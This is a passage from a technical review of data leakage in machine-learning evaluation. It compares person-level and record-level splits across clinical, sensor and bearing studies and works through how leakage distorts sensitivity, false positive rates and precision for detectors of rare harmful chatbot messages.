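Saeb and colleagues compared unit splits with window splits for diagnosis from phones and wearable sensors, where developers usually want a model that works on new patients. They began with an invented example. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier tested on each person after training on the other three misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%. If each person has ten records and the records are split without regard to whose they are, the training data already include 0.4 labelled as healthy and 0.6 labelled as Parkinson's, and accuracy is 100%.

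Saeb and colleagues took their real data from 30 people who wore a smartphone while doing six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Each of the 10,299 records summarised 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 features. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on data from 2, 10 or 30 people with 2, 10 or 30 cross-validation folds. They repeated each combination 100 times.

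| Set-up | Error with unit split | Error with window split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 folds | 27% | 2% |
| 30 people, 2 folds | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 30 folds | about 7% | about 2% |

Every participant did all six activities, so recognising a person does not by itself reveal the activity. The window split helps because the classifier was trained on examples of the same person walking or sitting. Rare-harm data are more like this than like diagnosis data, since most people who send a harmful message also send harmless ones.

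A simulation let the team compare both estimates with the true error. They generated each feature value as

a·β + b·u + c·v + d·ε

where β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u differs between people, v differs between records, and ε is a small term for the feature in the whole population. They fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, varied b and c from 0 to 2, and gave each of 4 to 32 simulated people 100 records with ten features. They then scored every trained classifier on ten new simulated people. The unit split came close to the error on these new people, while the window split put it far too low. With few people, raising b, the differences between people, sharply increased the error under the unit split but not under the window split. The gap was largest with few people and narrowed as their number grew, because recognising one person among many is harder.

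Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used such sensors for clinical predictions, and 28 of them (45%) used window splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% with window splits and 13.0% with unit splits. These papers studied different conditions with different data, so the split may account for only part of the difference.

The journal published the reviewers' objections and the reply together in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little argued that a unit split can itself mislead. In his model, every record is an independent draw from a mixture in which each person has their own typical range of values. A random split then gives the training and test sets the same distribution, as cross-validation requires, but a split by person does not. He supported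 this with speech data from people with Parkinson's disease. In the feature he examined, each person's values had a different distribution, yet successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

If few people are available and they differ greatly, leaving one out may remove a whole part of the pattern the model needs to learn. The model then performs poorly because it lacks data, which Little offered as another explanation for the higher errors under unit splits. The estimates also become unstable. *S2 Heart Sound Detects Aortic Valve Calcification Independent of Hemodynamic Changes*, a study in mice, reports that accuracy changed depending on which animals were in the training set.

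Little also objected that changing the split leaves the confound in place. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease. A unit split will not reveal this, and readers may trust the result because the developers followed the recommended procedure.

Saeb and colleagues replied that if researchers recruit people at random from the target population, a person left out of training is effectively the same as a future patient. They added that with a window split on a small dataset, a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. They agreed that predicting the course of a known patient's illness requires that patient's own data, but said the split must then be chronological.

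Little's model supports a window split if the next record comes from one of the same people. A new person brings a range of values that the training data do not contain, so the model covers new people only if they fall into a few types that the data already include. Suppose there were only ten ways of expressing suicidal intent and the data had one person for each. Training on all ten people would cover every type, but a unit split that left out one person at a time would always test the detector on a type missing from its training data, and would greatly understate its performance. If the data had ten people of each type, leaving one out would have little effect on the estimate.

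The activity data give a rough idea of how much a shortage of people matters. Under a unit split of the 30 people, the error fell from 9% with two folds, which leave 15 people for training, to about 7% with 30 folds, which leave 29. Training on fewer people therefore raises the error, but adding one more person to the 29 is unlikely to bring it down to the 2% measured under the window split.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues tested Little's explanation more directly in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019). They shuffled the diagnoses between people but gave all of a person's records the same one, so a classifier could predict the shuffled diagnosis only by recognising the person. With a window split of voice recordings from 22 people, the AUCs centred on 0.95. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores above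 a randomly chosen control, and 0.5 is guessing. The true diagnoses gave about the same result, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. The team found some underfitting with unit splits, but concluded that it could not explain the whole gap. Later experiments that checked both methods against separate people also support unit splits for diagnosis, including those by Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*.

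Both sides accept that a classifier can recognise people and that this can inflate its score. Little suggested running both splits and treating an unexpected gap between the results as a sign of such recognition. Neither side thinks a unit split is enough by itself. Saeb and colleagues conceded that developers still leak information about the test people if they keep adjusting a model after seeing its results. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, accepted Little's point about lost training data but held that when the application is clear, the intended use should decide the split. Little was warier of any such rule because data usually contain several confounds, some of them unknown.

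They left open how much a unit split understates performance when the data contain only a few, very different people, as is usual with rare harms. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, recommends running both splits and treating the window split's score as too high and the unit split's as too low. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the two scores are not guaranteed to bound the true performance. In two of the dialogue collections that Amini and colleagues studied, the window split gave the lower score.

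### A service with returning users

A test with the same users on both sides of the split represents using a detector on accounts whose labelled messages were in its training data. Most people who use a chatbot have used it before, but on a large service few of their accounts will be in that data. If developers label conversations from 50,000 accounts on a service with a billion weekly users, the training data covers at most 0.005% of those users. These accounts can send a larger share of the harmful messages, because developers seek out harmful accounts to label. The share can also be much higher on a small service, or lower where operators ban accounts after confirmed misuse.

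Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, dealt with a similar mismatch in biology. They studied programs that predict whether two proteins interact. These programs do better on proteins that appeared in their training data. Both proteins had appeared in training in more than 99% of the pairs in randomly drawn test sets, but in only 19.2% of all possible pairs of human proteins. Of all possible pairs, 49.2% had one protein that appeared in training and 31.6% had none. They proposed reporting a separate result for each of these three groups.

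A developer of a rare-harm detector can do the same in four steps:

1. Keep a random fifth of the accounts out of training entirely.
2. Train on the other accounts' messages from before a cut-off date.
3. Leave a gap as long as the usual wait for labels.
4. Test on later messages from both groups and report known and new accounts separately.

Deliberately holding out some accounts ensures that both groups cover the same dates. With a date split alone, the mix depends on which users happen to return. In *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, for example, the first 355 assessments went into training and the last 355 into the test, and only three patients had assessments in both. New users may also differ from the long-standing users whom the developer held out, so their results are worth reporting separately if the group is large enough.

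To get an overall figure, the developer weights each result by that group's share of real traffic, not its share of the test set:

sensitivity = h · S(known) + (1 − h) · S(new)

false positive rate = g · F(known) + (1 − g) · F(new)

Here h is the share of harmful messages that come from known accounts, and g is the share of harmless messages that do. S and F are the sensitivity and false positive rate in each group. In a hypothetical week of traffic, h is 10% and g is 2%.

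| | Known accounts | New accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 540 | 630 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 63% |
| Harmless messages | 40,000 | 1,960,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 200 | 19,600 | 19,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 1% | 0.99% |
| Precision | 31% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

A test using only known accounts would have given a sensitivity of 90%, but the detector finds 63% of the harmful messages in this traffic. Precision needs different weights from sensitivity, so it is simplest to calculate it from the total counts, which gives 630 / (630 + 19,800), or 3.1%.

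The developer can count how many messages come from known accounts, but this count mostly determines g, because nearly all messages are harmless. Estimating h requires a labelled sample of harmful messages from real traffic, and harmful messages from accounts that the detector missed are the hardest to find. Even without an estimate of h, the two separate results show that overall sensitivity lies between 60% and 90%, apart from sampling error. If few labelled accounts are still active, overall sensitivity will be close to 60%.

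## What happened when the same data were split both ways

Researchers in medicine and engineering have measured how much better a model scores when the people or machines in its test data also appear in its training data. They trained and tested the same type of model on the same data, once with a window split and once with a unit split. None of the data came from an AI system, but the results show how large the gap between the two scores can be and when to expect a large one.

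### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds, so the segment is the window and the person is the unit. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire and colleagues (2024) took two neural network designs from published studies that had used window splits and tested each one, unchanged, with both kinds of split.

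The first network had to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. Each person contributed up to 150 non-overlapping two-second segments. The network classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly with a window split (95% interval 99.1–100.0%), but only 53.0% with a unit split (43.1–64.8%), which is no better than guessing. The people with dementia were on average ten years older than the others, so a network could have done well on new people by detecting signs of age instead of disease, but this one apparently did not learn to do that either.

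The second network looked for epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients, who had 47 seizures in about 128 hours. This task is closer to finding harmful messages, because every patient has segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient does not reveal the label. Accuracy still fell from 79.1% (78.8–79.4%) with a window split to 65.1% (61.3–69.1%) with a unit split. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned what seizures look like in particular patients, or may have benefited from training on other parts of the seizures it was tested on. The seizures lasted a minute on average, or about 40 segments of 1.5 seconds, so a window split would put parts of nearly every seizure in both the training and test sets.

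These accuracies do not show what precision would be in real use. Seizures took up about 0.6% of the recorded time, but Brookshire and colleagues used equal amounts of data with and without seizures, 47 minutes of each. On balanced data,

accuracy = (sensitivity + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

so an accuracy of 65.1% tells us only that sensitivity was about 30 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 59.8% would score 65.1%, and so would one with 31.2% and 1%. On the full 128 hours, the precision of these two detectors would be about 0.9% and 16%. The seizure-free data also came from the beginning of each patient's recordings, which may leave out later activity that is easy to mistake for a seizure.

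Brookshire and colleagues also checked how 63 published EEG studies had split their data. They classed 17 as clearly keeping each person's data on one side of the split, 39 as using window splits, three as using both kinds and four as unclear. The search was not exhaustive. The 39 include papers that did not mention people when describing the split, and some that trained a separate model for each patient and so intentionally included that patient's data in training.

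Del Pup and colleagues compared the splits on a larger scale, training more than 100,000 models from four network designs. In one task, the network had to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people (81 people in total). In another, it had to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people (88 in total). In the third, 106 people moved their left or right fist or imagined doing so, and the network had to tell which of the four it was. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes.

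For both diagnoses, three of the four designs came close to 100% with a window split. With a unit split, the best design had a median of 85.4% for Parkinson's and 58.1% for the dementias, and the worst had 53.3% and 43.2%. Guessing would give 50% and 33%. Results for the best and worst groups of held-out people often differed by more than 30 points. The gap between the splits was much smaller for fist movements, which every participant performed in all four versions.

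Even the unit-split figures are probably a little too high. Del Pup and colleagues stopped training when results on the held-out people no longer improved, and then reported the results on those same people. When they repeated the experiment with separate people for stopping and reporting, most results fell. The network that did best on the diagnoses also changed, from DeepConvNet when a single held-out person was used for both (with a median of 100% for Parkinson's) to the smallest of the four networks when the people were separate.

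### A phone in a mine

Platte and colleagues compared splits directly in their smartphone study, in which a model uses magnetic readings to tell where in a mine someone is walking. They trained each of 112 settings of the model with a random split, with one phone held out, and with both a person and a phone held out. They measured macro precision, the precision for each place averaged over all 95 places. Guessing would give about 0.01.

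| Test data | Median macro precision |
|---|---|
| Random windows from the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone that was not in training | 0.797 |
| A person and a phone that were not in training | 0.532 |

Within the same setting, scores were higher under a random split than in a test on a new person, by a median of 0.413 (95% interval 0.336–0.443). This is partly because overlapping windows leave near-duplicates of test windows in the training data.

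The small number of people probably also contributed to the decline. Only two people walked the mine, so the models tested on a new person had learned from just one. In a second mine, the best models' scores fell similarly, from 0.999 with a random split to 0.611 with a new person. These figures provide little evidence about precision for rare harm, because every window belongs to one of the places and the data have no large harmless class to produce false alarms.

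### The same model on two test sets

Max Little objected that unit splits remove people the model needs to learn from, and his objection applies to all the comparisons so far. Changing the split changed the training data as well as the test data, so some of the lower scores may come from worse models. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, avoided this problem by training a model once and changing only the test set.

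The models detect damage in bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft. The unit is the physical bearing, and the window is a short stretch of its vibration. On recordings from Paderborn University, a neural network trained on the first three quarters of each training recording had an AUC of 0.986 on the remaining quarter, 0.869 on the same bearings running at a different speed or load, and 0.543 on bearings absent from the training data. All three tests used the same trained network, so a shortage of training data cannot explain the difference.

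In data from Case Western Reserve University, a network trained on a single recording of each type of fault had an AUC of 1.000 on the same bearings under other loads and 0.632 on new bearings. The gap was smaller in data from the University of Ottawa, where the AUC was 0.999 on the rest of the same recordings and 0.873 on new bearings. Each Ottawa bearing appears three times, first healthy, then slightly damaged and then badly damaged. Recognising the bearing therefore reveals which type of damage it may have, but not whether it is damaged yet. When the test included badly damaged bearings that the network had been trained on only in their earlier states, the AUC was 0.902, only 0.03 above the result for new bearings.

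These figures are for raw vibration signals. Converting the signals to other forms before training changed the size of the gap but never removed it. The gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.44 across all the datasets, input types and kinds of leakage that Vieira and colleagues tried.

They also found support for Little's point in another experiment. With the same amount of training data, models trained on more bearings did better on new ones. But this effect is separate from the gap between known and new bearings, which remains when the model stays the same.

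Window splits are common in this field too. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one gave no details. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%.

### Choosing the wrong model

The evidence suggests that a window split inflates some detectors' scores more than others, which makes it unreliable for choosing between them, even if a developer allows for the inflation. In the first mine, 83 of the 112 settings scored above 0.95 with a random split. Among these 83, the rank correlation between the random-split result and the result for a new person was −0.65, so settings that scored higher with a random split tended to do worse on a new person.

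One cause was the phone's tilt. Platte and colleagues trained models on readings of the magnetic field in three directions, with and without tilt. In the first mine, adding tilt raised median precision by 0.167 under a random split but lowered it by 0.049 when the models were tested on a new person. In the second mine, it lowered precision on a new person in all 144 pairs of models. This is probably because tilt reflects how a particular person holds a phone. A developer of a chat detector could have the same problem with features such as punctuation or message length, which may identify users better than they identify harm.

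Vieira and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulation where the right answer is known. They created 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features carried the real sign of a fault, with an average of 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. Another 48 features each marked one bearing, with an average of 8 for that bearing. All features had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On a new bearing, the best possible rule averages the three real features and flags a fault if the result is above 0.75. Its accuracy is

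Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features, scored above this limit when the test used bearings from its training data. No model could do that on new bearings except by luck. A decision tree that could ask only three yes-or-no questions in a row had less room to memorise bearings. It looked worse than logistic regression in the leaky test, but did better on new bearings once training included at least four.

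The simplest probe for Gemini is also a weighted sum. Even this simple probe has thousands of weights, so it could memorise users if the activations contain information about who is writing.

### Where the gap was small

*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) compared the splits for leukaemia detection, using 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people. An image network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each image into 1,280 numbers, which were used to train two standard classifiers. The AUC for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, was 0.920 with a window split and 0.880 with a unit split. For a support vector machine, it was 0.916 with a window split and 0.878 with a unit split.

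The gap of about 0.04 may be small because the image network was frozen, so its weights did not change during training. Albzour expects a larger gap for networks that can adapt to the look of each person's cells, but did not test this. Training a probe also leaves the monitored model unchanged, but that does not guarantee a small gap. Saeb and colleagues found a clear gap in activity data with features that were also fixed in advance.

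A unit-split score can also fall on new data when the gap between the two splits is small. On a separate set of images from 28 other people, the two types of classifier had AUCs of 0.744 and 0.781. Both lost more AUC between the unit split and the new set than between the two splits. These figures are uncertain because the new set has so few people. Even the best network in the study, with an AUC of about 0.88 on the new set, had a 95% interval of 0.767 to 0.934 when Albzour resampled whole patients.

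*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that leakage can be minor. It measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. Each experiment ran the same cross-validation with and without one mistake.

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Computing scaling or similar preprocessing from all the data | at most 0.005 |
| Stopping training according to the test data | 0.008 |
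| Picking the best of several models on the test data | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

Selecting features on all the data had little effect at typical dataset sizes, but added 0.018 in datasets with many features per row. Text datasets often have many features per row, so selecting the 100 most useful words, as in the example, still needs care. Ignoring time order added an average of 0.023 in datasets with real changes over time.

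Roth's results suggest that developers should worry more about repeated choices on the test data than about scaling. They are much less informative about window splits, because Roth treats the rows of each table as independent and leaves grouped data as an open question. Roth points out that if several rows come from the same person, they can end up on both sides of the split even in the "clean" version of an experiment. The increases would then leave out the benefit the model gets from recognising that person.

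### Rare events at their natural frequency

The most useful comparison for a rare-harm detector would use data in which harmful events are as rare as in practice and report sensitivity and precision under both splits. Suitable data include continuous seizure recordings, card payments with occasional fraud, and movement data with occasional falls. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, and none of the studies above is one. Brookshire and colleagues balanced their seizure data, and about two-thirds of the cells in Albzour's data were malignant. Albzour reported only AUC for the two splits, as did Vieira and colleagues. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it cannot show how many alarms would be false.

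The bearing study does allow a comparison of false positive rates. In separate runs with better-tuned networks, Vieira and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of the faults in new Paderborn bearings. The networks then wrongly flagged 24% of the windows without damage to the inner ring and 60% of those without damage to the outer ring. When the test used later parts of the training recordings, the AUC for the same type of input rounded to 1.000, which leaves almost no room for false alarms at 90% sensitivity. The comparison is only approximate because the training data differed between these runs, but it suggests that a leaky test can hide most of a detector's false alarms.

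### What makes the gap large

A label that never changes within a unit gives a model the easiest shortcut, because recognising the unit is enough to get the label right. In both EEG studies, the gap was larger for diagnoses than for tasks in which each person had several labels. Rare-harm data fall between these two cases. Labels vary for users who send harmful messages, but most users never send one, and recognising one of those users is enough to get the label right. If every window inherits the label of its conversation, labels never vary within a conversation and the data resemble the Alzheimer's comparison.

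Overlap can produce a large gap even when labels vary within each unit, as they did in the mine. Roth's experiments with copied rows show that the effect depends on the model. When 10% of the rows had copies on the other side of the split, the effect, measured relative to how much it varied between datasets, was three times as large for decision trees as for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature separately.

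A model with more weights does not always have a larger gap. The largest of Del Pup and colleagues' four networks was the only one that did not score close to 100% on the diagnoses when the data were split by window. The gap depends on how easily a model can store something about each unit, and the model's design and input affect this as well as its size.

When a dataset has few units, a model can more easily tell them apart by features specific to each one, and it has fewer examples from which to learn what they have in common. In the bearing simulation, adding bearings to the training data raised accuracy on new bearings and reduced the benefit of leakage. Saeb and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated patients. Harmful examples often come from a few accounts, so a dataset with 50,000 users may have few units with harmful examples.

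The effect of the number of windows per unit is harder to judge, because none of these studies varied it alone. The EEG and leukaemia data had roughly 100 to 270 windows per person, yet the gaps ranged from very small to very large. With this many windows, almost every test window has another window from the same person in training, so adding more can only help the model learn each person's distinctive patterns better.

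The gap also depends on how hard it is to generalize to new units. Leaky scores tend to be near the maximum whatever the task, so the gap is widest where the model generalizes worst. Del Pup and colleagues' smallest network scored close to 100% on both Parkinson's and the dementias with a window split, but with a unit split its score fell far less for Parkinson's than for the dementias.

The table lists the results from the largest gap to the smallest, although the order is rough because the studies used different measures. No single factor explains this order. For Del Pup and colleagues, the table shows the results for the smallest network, and for the bearings, it shows the results on raw vibration signals.

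| Data and study | Units | Label fixed within a unit? | Model | Measure | Window split | Unit split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, Brookshire and colleagues | 98 people | Yes | Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Place in a mine, Platte and colleagues | 2 people | No | Recurrent network | Macro precision | 0.992 | 0.532 |
| Paderborn bearings, Vieira and colleagues | 17 bearings | Yes | Convolutional network | AUC | 0.986 | 0.543 |
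| Dementias, Del Pup and colleagues | 88 people | Yes | Convolutional network | Balanced accuracy | Near 100% | 58.1% |
| Case Western bearings, Vieira and colleagues | 9 bearings | Yes | Convolutional network | AUC | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Parkinson's, Del Pup and colleagues | 81 people | Yes | Convolutional network | Balanced accuracy | Near 100% | 85.4% |
| Seizures, Brookshire and colleagues | 14 people | No | Convolutional network | Accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% |
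| Ottawa bearings, Vieira and colleagues | 20 bearings | No | Convolutional network | AUC | 0.999 | 0.873 |
| Leukaemia cells, Albzour | 73 people | Not stated | LightGBM on frozen features | AUC | 0.920 | 0.880 |

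## What leakage does to sensitivity and precision when harm is rare

How many of a detector's alarms are false in real use depends on the prevalence π, the sensitivity S and the false positive rate F. Among N cases, πN are harmful, and the detector flags πSN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the harmful flags by all flags gives

precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

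Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem. It is often easier to work with the ratio of true alarms to false ones:

true alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × S/F

When harm is rare and false alarms far outnumber true ones, precision is approximately πS/F, where π is the prevalence of harm, S is sensitivity and F is the false positive rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this approximation to show that precision approaches zero as an event gets rarer, if S and F stay the same.

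Because only the ratio S/F matters, the effect of an error in S or F depends on its relative, not absolute, size. If a detector catches at least half of all harm, an error in S can change the ratio by at most a factor of two. An error in F of only a fraction of a percentage point can change it by a factor of five or fifty.

### One detector, two test results

The rest of this section uses an invented detector as an example. One message in 1,000 is harmful. Under a window split, the detector's measured sensitivity is 95% and its measured false positive rate is 0.1%. Under a unit split with the same threshold, they are 70% and 0.5%.

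| Per million messages | Window split | Unit split |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 1,000 harmful | 950 | 700 |
| Flagged, of 999,000 harmless | 999 | 4,995 |
| All flags | 1,949 | 5,695 |
| Precision | 48.7% | 12.3% |

If new users behave like those in the unit split, an operator who planned for 1,949 flags per million messages will get almost three times as many. Reviewers will read about eight flagged messages for each harmful one, instead of the two they expected from the test results.

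Most of the loss in precision comes from the error in the false positive rate. That error is only 0.4 percentage points, but on its own it would have lowered precision by 33 points, to 16.0%. The 25-point error in sensitivity would have lowered precision by less than 8 points on its own, to 41.2%.

The same two pairs of rates give very different results at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Precision, window split | Precision, unit split | False alarms per million, window split | False alarms per million, unit split |
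|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 99.1% | 94.0% | 900 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 90.6% | 58.6% | 990 | 4,950 |
| 0.1% | 48.7% | 12.3% | 999 | 4,995 |
| 0.05% | 32.2% | 6.5% | 1,000 | 4,998 |
| 0.01% | 8.7% | 1.4% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

On a balanced test set, precision would fall by 0.6 points, which a developer might reasonably ignore. At a prevalence of 0.05%, OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, precision falls to a fifth of the figure measured with the window split. The gap is widest at a prevalence of about 0.27%, where it reaches 45 percentage points. At lower prevalence the gap narrows because both precision figures approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing towards 6.8.

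### How leakage changes each rate

Sensitivity rises when the detector recognises the few people who send harmful messages. The hypothetical detector misses 30% of harmful messages from new users, so to raise its sensitivity from 70% to 95%, it has to catch five out of six of the harmful messages it would otherwise miss.

The false positive rate falls when the detector recognises harmless users who are easy to mistake for harmful ones, such as a novelist who writes about suicide or a nurse who asks about overdoses. Suppose such users send 10,000 of the 999,000 harmless messages. When these users are new to the detector, it flags 4,095 of their messages and 900 of everyone else's. With a window split, the training data contain other messages from the same users, labelled harmless. The detector learns to associate the novelist's characters and style, for example, with that label, and it flags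 only 99 of the 10,000 messages. Total false positives fall from 4,995 to 999, although the detector does no better on the other 99% of harmless messages.

Leakage does not always change both rates. In *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017), Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which software vulnerabilities would have a published exploit (a program that demonstrates an attack). They compared a random split of 38,129 vulnerabilities with a split that put all those disclosed after 1 January 2015 in the test set. The paper does not report false positive rates, so those below are calculated from its other figures.

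| | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65.1% | 34.2% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Share of test cases with an exploit | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Precision | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 90.2% |

Here the false positive rate hardly moved, and the random split overstated sensitivity instead. Exploits were also rarer in the later data. Bullough and colleagues judged that this could not explain most of the loss in performance. That is right for sensitivity, which does not depend on how common exploits are in the test, but the lower share of exploits accounts for roughly half of the fall in precision. At a share of 16.7%, the formula gives a precision of about 63% with the rates from the split by date. A developer comparing precision across two splits should therefore calculate both figures at the same prevalence.

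### A threshold set on leaked validation data

Developers often set a detector's threshold by choosing the false positive rate they will accept. For a rate of 0.1%, they use the score that only one in 1,000 harmless validation messages exceeds. If the validation messages come from users who are also in the training data, a novelist's harmless messages get low scores because the detector was trained on other messages from that novelist. The threshold is then too low for novelists the detector has never seen.

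A small shift in scores is enough. Assume that the scores of harmless validation messages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the threshold at 3.09. If harmless messages from new users score 0.51 higher on average, the false positive rate in service is

1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.51) = 1 − Φ(2.58) ≈ 0.5%

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The same shift does more damage, in relative terms, the stricter the target:

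| Target on leaked validation data | Rate in service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 6.8 |

Rare-harm detectors need strict thresholds, so they fall at the end of this table where the effect of leakage is worst. But the size of the shift is invented, and measurements of it in real detectors are hard to find.

The validation data need to be split by unit as well as the test data. If only the test data were split this way, the test would give the correct false positive rate of 0.5%, but the developer could not then adjust the threshold on the test data without leaking test information. If the validation data were also split by unit, and assuming that scores for harmful messages are also normally distributed with the same spread, she would have set the threshold at 3.60. The detector would then have a false positive rate of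 0.1%, a sensitivity of 50% and a precision of 34%. She might or might not prefer this to a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 12%, but she could not see that choice from the leaked validation data.

An operator can notice the error in service from the flag rate, without labelling any messages. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so most flags are false alarms. Based on the leaked figures, the operator would expect 1,949 flags per million messages, but sees 5,695. Harm would have to be about five times as common as assumed to produce that many flags at the reported rates. A change in the harmless traffic could also raise the flag rate, so a high rate is a reason to investigate but not proof of leakage.

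### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling adds copies or synthetic variants of rare cases until the classes are balanced. Doing this before the split inflates sensitivity in the same way as the reworded messages in the earlier example. It also makes about half of the test cases harmful. Even if the copies didn't raise the invented detector's sensitivity, its precision on this test would be 99.3%, compared with 12.3% in service.

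In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), a model reached an AUC of 0.95 on supposedly held-out data when SMOTE, which interpolates between similar examples to create new ones, was applied before the split. The AUC was 0.48 when SMOTE was applied after the split and 0.49 without it, so the model did no better than chance. The paper also reproduces eleven published studies, and came close to their reported results only by oversampling before the split.

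This is an extreme case, because the model had learned nothing it could use on new data and the whole score came from the leak. In Roth's experiments on tabular datasets, oversampling raised the AUC by an average of 0.247 in samples of 50 rows, 0.109 in samples of 500 and 0.069 in samples of 2,000. Roth attributes the decline to the model relying less on the copies when it has more real data to learn from. On 777 imbalanced datasets, SMOTE inflated the results as much as plain copying did, so interpolation does not reduce the inflation. Roth describes the oversampling in one place as happening before the split and in another as not crossing it, and the figures are hard to interpret without knowing which is correct.

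For a rare-harm detector, the number of harmful examples probably matters more than the total number of rows. A dataset of 200,000 messages with 50 harmful ones may behave more like Roth's small samples than the large ones, though Roth did not test this. In *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2024) compared the two orders of oversampling and splitting on 15 datasets of features computed from medical scans. As the title indicates, Demircioğlu also warns of high bias when oversampling comes first.

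### Enriched test sets

Test sets often have to contain a higher proportion of harm than real traffic. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that for a disease with one case per 10,000 healthy people, a realistic test set would need 10,000 labelled healthy people for each patient. Researchers therefore often keep all the rare cases and only a sample of the others, so the precision they measure needs to be corrected.

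The correction is simple if the harmless test cases are a random sample of harmless traffic. Take an enriched test set with 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages. Under the unit split, the invented detector flags 700 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, so its precision on the test set is 93.3%. In traffic there are 999 harmless messages for each harmful one, and in the test set only ten. Each harmless test message therefore stands for 99.9 in traffic, and the 50 false alarms become 4,995:

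700 / (700 + 50 × 99.9) = 12.3%

Putting the measured S and F into the precision formula gives the same answer. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against prevalence on a logarithmic scale, so readers can look up the precision for their own traffic.

They also argue against discarding harmful cases to make the test set match real prevalence. With 10,000 harmless messages, the developer would have to cut her 1,000 harmful messages to ten, and each miss would lower the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. It is better to measure S and F as accurately as possible and calculate precision afterwards. Brabec and colleagues prove that if S and F each lie within a given relative margin of their measured values, the range of possible precision is never wider than the larger of the two margins. This guarantee does not apply to the example with leakage, where the true F is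 five times the measured one, far outside any such margin.

Reweighting does not remove leakage either. Under the window split, this test set would have produced 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99.0%. Reweighting lowers that to the same misleading 48.7% as before.

The mix of harmless test messages also affects the measured false positive rate. Developers often deliberately add difficult ones, such as fiction about suicide. If half the harmless test messages came from the novelists and nurses in the example, the measured rate would be 20.5%. To recover the 0.5% that applies to real traffic, the developer has to measure the rate separately for difficult and ordinary messages and weight each by its share of that traffic. Adding many trivially harmless messages makes the measured rate too low.

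A 2025 competition on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus combined an enriched test set with a correction for prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 23,176 images without early cancer and 3,232 with it. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the organisers kept all the normal images and drew about 232 cancer images, giving a ratio of 100 to 1. They then scored the entries partly by precision at a sensitivity of 90%. At that ratio and sensitivity, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of 15%, and it would need a false positive rate of 0.9% to reach a precision of 50%. Several of the 11 teams' methods separated the two kinds of image well overall, but precision stayed low for most.

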